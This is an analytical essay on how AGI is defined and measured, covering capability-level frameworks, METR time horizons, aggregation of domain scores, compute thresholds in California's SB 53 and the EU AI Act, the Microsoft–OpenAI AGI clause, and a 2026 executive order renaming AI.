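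Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark for their framework, because choosing the tasks is a huge job that needs many points of view. They also left open what share of the tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They write that a system that passes the majority can count as having the level for practical purposes, but they also expect the required share to be very high. A system that passes 70 per cent of the tasks would therefore meet the first standard but probably not the second. It is easier to show that a system doesn't have a level, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

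According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it. Morris and colleagues describe generality as a range of tasks, which allows for degrees, but their grid has only two columns for it.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the overall level. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of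 people the system beats.

The reference group is less demanding than "skilled adults", but the natural pass mark, beating the median person in all ten faculties, is strict because few people in the sample could meet it. Burnell and colleagues have so far shown profiles only for hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them.

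The names of the levels have also acquired other meanings. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that OpenAI's model Astra had reached "competent AGI". It used Forrester's own definition, published 13 months earlier, which requires a system to be effective in a specific domain under close supervision. A system that met only that description would be in the narrow column of DeepMind's grid.

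### Definitions by length of task

Other definitions use time as the scale. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. The demands grow with *t*, so people can ask how far a system has progressed instead of whether it is AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including "complex, months-long projects", which is near the far end of such a scale.

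METR also measures something narrower, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. Next, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the experts took. In simplified form the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time experts take to do the task, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half. Because the horizon is measured in experts' time, a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February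 2026.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't make a model a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. Ngo's definition requires a model to outperform most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's figure requires success half the time on one family of tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that METR's graph doesn't show whether a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot, and that a 50 per cent success rate gives little information about reliability.

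METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon at this higher standard was only 27 minutes. Extending the same curve to 95 per cent would give about two minutes. That extrapolation is probably too low, because METR (2026) found that its curves tend to be too shallow and that reasonable alternatives could as much as double the 80 per cent horizons of recent models. Even so, changing the pass mark can affect the measured horizon more than switching from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

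Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR had already listed several ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score them all, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real tasks are much shorter, and that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

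Other evidence points the opposite way. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites a result from the research group Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch believes this would take a human engineer weeks, far longer than the 12-hour time horizon METR estimated for the same model. These findings are compatible because someone rebuilding an existing program knows exactly what the result should do, while someone in an office often has to work out what the task is. A time horizon therefore applies to a particular kind of task, which any definition that uses one has to specify.

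### Ten domains and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognitive ability into ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on which mental abilities tend to go together in people. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI.

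| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has parts that are scored separately. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. Neither model got any points for long-term storage, which means keeping new information, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday.

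The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, but people grade systems using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that readers can judge whether a grader was reasonable. The "well-educated adult" is also more accomplished than the phrase suggests, since Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score stands for mastery of all the tested areas, well beyond a college degree.

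### How the combining rule changes the result

GPT-5's scores in the ten domains, each out of 100, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is the published 57 per cent. An earlier version of the paper gave 58 per cent.

This ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence doesn't work like that, because someone who cannot form memories is not rescued by being good at algebra. He replaces the average with the generalised mean, which for ten scores is:

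*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much high scores in some domains can make up for low scores in others. At *p* = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. Two domains at 50 and 50 give 50 whatever *p* is. Two domains at 90 and 10 also give 50 at *p* = 1, but they give 40 at *p* = ½ and 18 at *p* = −1, where the formula is the harmonic mean.

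At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place. This is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For just two scores, 90 and 10, it would be the square root of 900, which is 30. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, so its geometric mean is zero regardless of its other nine scores.

The next table shows the result of applying each rule to GPT-5's current scores and to the same scores with storage raised to 1 or 30 out of 100.

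| Rule | Storage at 0 | Storage at 1 | Storage at 30 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 57 | 57 | 60 | How much of the tested ground does the system cover? |
| *p* = ½ | 49 | 50 | 57 | How much does it cover, with a modest penalty for gaps? |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 39 | 54 | Does it have at least something in every domain, in good balance? |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 9 | 49 | How far do its worst domains hold it back? |
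| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 30 | How weak is its weakest domain? |

The second column of results shows a problem with the stricter rules. A rise of one point in a hundred, too small for most users to notice, lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 39. Hendrycks and colleagues award points in coarse steps, so a system that scores zero may still have a little ability, and rounding that ability down to zero can largely determine the geometric mean.

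Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 so that the measure doesn't depend on a single value of *p*. It shows how well a system's score holds up as strong domains are allowed to make up less and less for weak ones. On the earlier scores, GPT-5 gets about 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent. Using the current scores would change GPT-5's result by less than a point. A zero in any domain lowers the result sharply. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average 90 per cent but get only about 38 per cent on Fourati's measure.

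A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but Fourati's published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 because he replaces zeros with one millionth. With ten scores, a replaced zero multiplies the mean by the tenth root of a millionth, which is about a quarter. Replacing zeros with one trillionth would have given 4. The 24 per cent figure depends much less on this choice.

Fourati supports the 24 per cent figure by noting that it is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two different tests aren't on the same scale. GPT-5 would have scored lower on a harder set of puzzles without being any less coherent.

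Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that a total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but has no long-term storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. For most purposes this is more useful than any formula, because readers can tell what is wrong from a zero for storage but not from an overall score of 24 per cent.

### Whether the domains and weights suit machines

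Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they call this one of many possible configurations. The choice affects scores considerably. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 63 if long-term storage were left out, and fall to 51 if the weight on long-term storage were doubled to 20 per cent.

How the domains are divided can matter even more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces psychologist Kevin McGrew's older list of 16 broad human abilities, which treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If GPT-5's two memory scores were combined into one domain at 20 out of 100, its ordinary average over nine domains would be 61. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54, with no change in what the model can do.

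Taking the domains from psychology still has an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the design with fixing its structure in advance, so a company can't meet the definition by keeping only the domains its model is good at. The paper also asks for disclosure of the remaining choices, and notes that the definition doesn't say whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

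A deeper objection is that the theory describes people. People who do well in one domain tend to do well in others, so psychologists can infer a good deal from a short test. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so a good result in one domain is much weaker evidence of a good result in another. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that applying these categories to language models may be a category error. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts the categories as a way to keep a set of tests from all using one familiar format, but argues that this doesn't establish that abilities are related in machines as they are in people. It also cites a study in which models' rankings on human psychological questionnaires failed to predict their rankings on matching practical tasks.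 For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues claim less for their own ten faculties, which they offer as a practical starting point. They expect some human categories to be irrelevant to machines and some machine abilities to have no human counterpart. Both replies are good reasons to use the domains as a checklist, but they don't justify treating a total as a quantity of intelligence, because that depends on the abilities being related to one another as they are in people.

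### Memory that a tool supplies

A person with amnesia who keeps a careful notebook can still get to appointments. Whether that person has a memory depends on why someone is asking, and the same is true of a model that saves notes to a file or searches a database.

Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't count the notebook. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model may hold a whole project in its context window (the text it can take in at once) because it can't retain anything afterwards. They argue that this is inefficient and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Epoch's rebuilt toolkit is only weak evidence against that argument, since a job that takes an engineer weeks may not require a model to remember weeks of events.

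Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the model alone may behave quite unlike the product people use. They concede that a system with internet access could then pass a history test without remembering any history, and that the intelligence credited to a model would depend on the software around it. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task.

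Burnell and colleagues' approach is better for a regulator who wants to know what a product can do, because a product that does something with the help of tools still does it. A researcher who wants to know what current training methods fail to produce needs to test the model without external memory. The choice has a large effect under the stricter rules for combining scores, where even one point for storage would raise GPT-5's overall score well above zero.

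### Old scores and newer models

The totals of 27 and 57 per cent describe models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their table for its "frontier model". No comparable score for a 2026 model seems to exist. Fourati also applied his method to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but he used 17 other benchmarks, so those results aren't comparable with the earlier totals. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but nobody can check the prediction without new scores.

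In some domains, the score can no longer show progress. By late 2026 models were solving open research problems in mathematics, but GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 in that domain, so a model that proves new theorems would get the same score. This ceiling is not a flaw in a test of whether a system matches an educated adult, but it means that the total will not reflect most progress above that level and can rise only through gains in areas such as memory and vision.

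METR has a different problem, because it wants to keep measuring. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Lee reports that, as a result, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus replies that requiring 80 or 95 per cent success would leave plenty of room to measure improvement on the same tasks. A higher threshold would help for a while, but it wouldn't show how models do on projects that last months.

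METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent produces more. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It tested six models, which could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so the newer models had clearly improved on GPT-5 but were still cost-effective only for small jobs.

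Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Staff told METR that AI still contributed to research mainly as an assistant rather than fully autonomously. Anthropic's models had not met METR's definition of AGI, which requires automating the vast majority of non-physical work.

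## Fixing a definition in law or contract, and deciding who applies it

METR could give its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic as a range, but a law has to make clear whether a company must file a safety report on a model. The company needs to know this in time to write the report.

### Why laws use proxies

Legislators who regulate powerful AI mostly worry about what a model could do to people, but they can't test its abilities until it has been trained, and any harm appears later still. A duty to take precautions that began only with proof of danger would often begin too late. So a legislature picks a proxy, something officials can observe early that usually goes along with what they care about. Minimum driving ages work the same way, since a fifteen-year-old's age is easier to check than their judgement behind the wheel.

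For AI, the usual proxy is training compute. A developer can work it out in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed it expects to get in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose it has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to get 40 per cent of that speed, or 2 × 10^19 operations a second in total. Sixty days contain about 5.2 million seconds, so a sixty-day run takes about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The developer can therefore tell months ahead that this run will pass a threshold of 10^26, and that shortening it to 57 days would keep it below the threshold.

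### The triggers in California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The law would therefore not cover a program trained only on protein structures, however much compute it used.

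A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, even if the run is unfinished. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large one must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

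The legislature included revenue in the definition to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, even though revenue isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a compliance department.

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Training compute serves only as evidence of these capabilities. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will, but may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission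 can also classify a model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The capability standard in the European definition rises as the best models improve. If the best model in January can do 60 of 100 hard tasks, a new model that also does 60 has high-impact capabilities. If the best model in December can do 85, a new model that does 60 does not have them. The compute figure that triggers the presumption stays at 10^25 until the Commission uses its power to change it. A model could therefore end up well above the compute figure but well below the capability standard, and its developer would have to argue that it is an exception.

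California's figure seems to have been stable in its first year. In August, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, still described SB 53's threshold as 10^26. Californian legislators chose that number to decide who files reports, and the researchers also used it to decide which places host a frontier developer. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both countries counted as having no frontier developer because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model above the threshold by the end of July.

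### Two models under both laws

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A large model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer then adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A small model with 100 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10^24.

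| Model | Training compute | Developer's revenue in the previous year | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7.8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Outside the law | No presumption, though the Commission could still classify it |
| Large model before reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^25 | $300 million | Outside the law, unless the developer already intends to pass 10^26 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
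| Large model after reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | $300 million | Frontier model, with the lighter duties | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| The same large model two years later | 1.1 × 10^26 | $600 million | Frontier model, with the heavier duties | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |

The last two rows describe the same model. In California, the developer's duties grew because its revenue grew. In Europe, revenue does not affect the classification, and the large model's training compute was already six times the threshold before reinforcement learning began.

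### Ability gained after training

The small model is the harder case. Suppose the model tester tries it on her twenty practice networks, with a modest number of tokens for each, and it gets into four. Six months later a customer gives it better tools and ten million tokens per network, and it gets into fourteen, although its training compute hasn't changed. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so each attempt takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or around one four-millionth of what the training took.

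The small model's status doesn't change in California either, because SB 53 counts only computation used to make or modify a model. The European count is a little wider, since a recital to the AI Act includes generating synthetic training data, but it still covers only work done to improve a model before deployment. If the developer fine-tuned the model on its successful break-ins, that computation would count under SB 53 but would probably be far too little to reach the threshold.

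The Commission could still look at the small model's capabilities directly, but it would have to decide how much computation to allow the models it compares. If the most advanced models, given the same ten million tokens, break into nineteen networks, the small model doesn't match them. Yet the small model is as much of a problem for a hospital with a poorly defended network as it would be if no better model existed.

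In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI give reasons to expect more such cases. They use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. Some come from using more computation when a model runs. A technique that combines many attempts at an answer brought a four-billion-parameter model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

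Other gains come from the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Gains also come from restricted assets that the developer never had, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

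These are selected successes, and Goemans and colleagues accept that extra computation can replace training only within limits. They also think that better underlying models make some of these additions more effective, so training still matters. But their argument weakens the assumption that a regulator can tell what a model will be able to do from how its developer trained it. They suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute ceiling. A statute could adopt that wording, but it would need to name the resources, and that figure would also go out of date.

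### How a threshold ages

The American export threshold of the 1990s, which started at 195 million theoretical operations per second, was part of the controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among supplier countries. If computer speeds double every two years, a common version of Moore's law, they rise 32-fold in a decade, so a limit that at first covered only rare machines soon covers ordinary ones. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that, even with six revisions in that time, the controls became steadily worse at keeping adversaries from the computing power they needed.

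Updating the number sooner would have solved only part of that problem. The officials cared about what a foreign military could compute, and the speed of a single exported machine became an increasingly poor measure of that.

A fixed compute threshold for AI can cover too many models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. As chips become cheaper, more developers exceed the threshold, including some whose models are far behind the frontier. As training methods improve, developers can also reach a given ability with fewer operations, so some dangerous models fall below the threshold. Raising it reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. The California legislature anticipated some of this, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

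The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a person can tell before training or deployment that a definition applies, how simple that judgement is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. The department can only recommend, so changing the number will take a new law. The European Commission can amend its figure by delegated act, a quicker procedure that doesn't reopen the whole statute.

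The Californian criteria mostly favour compute, except that outsiders can't see how many operations a company used. Schwab and colleagues had to rely on published third-party estimates. These are good enough to show that a model is far below the threshold, but they would be little help if the developer stopped training after 57 days.

### Compute thresholds and capability tests

The case for compute is that a developer can know the figure early and measure it with existing equipment at almost no cost. A rule based on compute also treats companies alike if they used the same amount, which makes it hard for an official to favour one over another. Its great weakness is that it measures the effort that goes into a model rather than what the model can do.

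A capability test comes much closer to measuring what legislators worry about. A rule based on one can cover a small model that can break into networks and exempt a large one that can't. But nobody can run the test until the model has been trained, and it takes specialists' time. The result also depends on how well testers elicit the model's abilities, and a developer that would face heavier duties after a high score has a reason not to try very hard. Tests also become outdated, as METR's did.

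The two approaches are more useful together. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to decide which companies have to examine their models, and requires the large companies to state their own thresholds for dangerous capability and explain how they test for them. The compute figure then only has to be low enough that few dangerous models escape examination, a much easier requirement to meet than identifying the dangerous ones. California's compute figure may still be too high, because the small model in the example falls below it and is never examined.

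The legislative aide could copy this design for his bill on breaking into networks and add the European backstop. Developers above a compute threshold would have to test their models on an agreed set of networks, and an official could order the same test for a smaller model if there was evidence that it had become good at breaking in. Small developers couldn't rule out such an order in advance, but that seems fair if the official has to give reasons and the order requires only a test.

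### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on how the contract defined AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the two companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

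OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI arrived early, and Microsoft stood to lose. The definition in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", would have left the two companies much room for legal dispute.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in financial terms. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a sum of about $100 billion. The reported figure refers to profits, not revenue, which matters because the business has such high costs.

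This is a very poor definition of general intelligence. The reported wording has no time limit, so a useful but unremarkable product that could earn $5 billion a year for twenty years might qualify, while a system that could do every job in the economy might not if competition had driven prices down to cost. But the definition suited the purpose of the contract quite well. It kept Microsoft's access in place until the technology could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were due. It also replaced a question about minds with one about money, which companies are used to arguing over. Applying it still required judgement, because the "ability to generate" profits is a forecast, and the two parties had opposing interests in how optimistic that forecast was.

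In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 date limited what either side could lose over those methods in a dispute about the definition.

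On 27 February 2026 a joint statement confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The sentence confirming this didn't restate the definition. If the definition was still the financial one, the panel's main task would have been to forecast profits, and accountants might have been better suited to that than computer scientists.

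Two months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. This is a strong inference from the published terms, because they now use fixed dates instead of the arrival of AGI, and the companies don't need a panel to decide whether a date has passed.

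### Authority to certify AGI

By answering what looked like a scientific question, the expert panel would have taken valuable rights from one company and given them to another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) treats this as a general problem, because whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival. That announcement can raise a company's valuation, trigger a regulation or change what a government buys.

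The argument depends on the claim that more evidence won't settle whether a system is AGI. To support this, the paper applies six approaches to defining AGI to one bold statement, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The statement could be certified under the approach based on task performance, but not under three others, based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic approach gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth rejects yes-or-no verdicts. A panel that knew everything about the systems would still have to choose an approach, and its choice would decide the result. Certifying AGI is therefore partly an exercise of institutional authority.

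A single author chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are best read as an illustration. The paper calls for independent scoring. The general point holds without those verdicts, because GPT-5's total on the ten domains also depended on the rule for combining its scores.

In response, the paper proposes an audit that separates five questions people tend to conflate: who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the certificate, and who may revise the definition. A definition isn't false just because its author has a stake in it, but when a firm writes the safety standard for its own products, others have good reason to want someone else to certify them. Most of these questions have definite answers for the contract and the two statutes.

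| | Microsoft and OpenAI after October 2025 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition | The two companies | The state legislature | The European Parliament and Council |
| Who applies it first | OpenAI, by declaring AGI | The developer, by counting operations | The developer, by notifying the Commission |
| Who can contradict the first answer | The expert panel | The state attorney general, in court | The Commission |
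| Who can change the definition | The two companies | The legislature, with yearly advice | The Commission for the compute figure, Parliament and Council for the rest |

The company applies the definition first in every column because it has the facts. This is hard to avoid, and it does little harm if someone with no stake in the answer can check it. A regulator with access to a company's records can check a count of operations in an afternoon. Checking a declaration of AGI means choosing among rival definitions, so a panel with that job needs a written definition before it starts.

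The paper also covers countries that take their definitions from elsewhere. It uses "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's ability to contest, certify and revise a category it has imported. Schwab and colleagues found little of it in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which exclude the United States and China. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where their quality matters least. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

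A government that takes charge of a definition may have interests of its own, such as promoting a domestic industry or making an unpopular technology more popular.

### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order puts no obligations on private parties and has no penalties.

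Under the executive order, the new term "Super Intelligence" for now covers whatever the federal statute already covers as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI* (2026) summarises that definition as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. A spam filter or a program that recommends films probably fits this definition and would therefore count as Super Intelligence.

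The administration's main reason is that the name no longer fits the technology. The order describes frontier systems as far beyond what the field's founders envisioned, and as amplifying human ingenuity instead of merely imitating it. Trump himself objects to the word "artificial". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he told the United Nations it makes the technology "sound fake". According to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel also worried that the name made the research seem phony, and John McCarthy, who introduced it in 1955, later thought "machine intelligence" would have been better.

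Hindustan Times gives a more practical reason for the new name, which is supposed to improve public opinion of the technology. It cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Critics have objected that specialists already use "superintelligence" in something like Bostrom's sense. In remarks to the journal *Nature* that appear in Nautilus, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies" and said the term would lose its meaning if the new usage caught on. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", whose readers might not know whether it was about current chatbots or a hypothetical system cleverer than any human.

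Others think the name oversells the products. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing", and the ethicist Simon Coghlan says it exaggerates what AI can currently do. Coghlan's objection is weaker for models that solve open problems in mathematics than for the other systems the order covers. The order's reasons all concern frontier systems, but its definition covers nearly everything ever sold as AI. Even if all those reasons are right, they don't justify applying the new name to a spam filter.

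The order may still produce a new definition. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a definition that reflects the abilities of frontier systems, and to assess whether it should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, and the order does not require the White House to publish one.

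Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can change the statute. A change could matter much more than the renaming because, as Mondaq points out, contract requirements, reporting obligations and grant programmes rely on the present definition. If Congress replaced it with one that covered only systems of extraordinary ability, some rules might stop applying to ordinary software for screening job applicants, even though no one had argued that those rules were wrong.

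The president has gone further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon require the new term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and a cost-benefit analysis. The rule could also face a First Amendment challenge because it would compel companies to use particular words.

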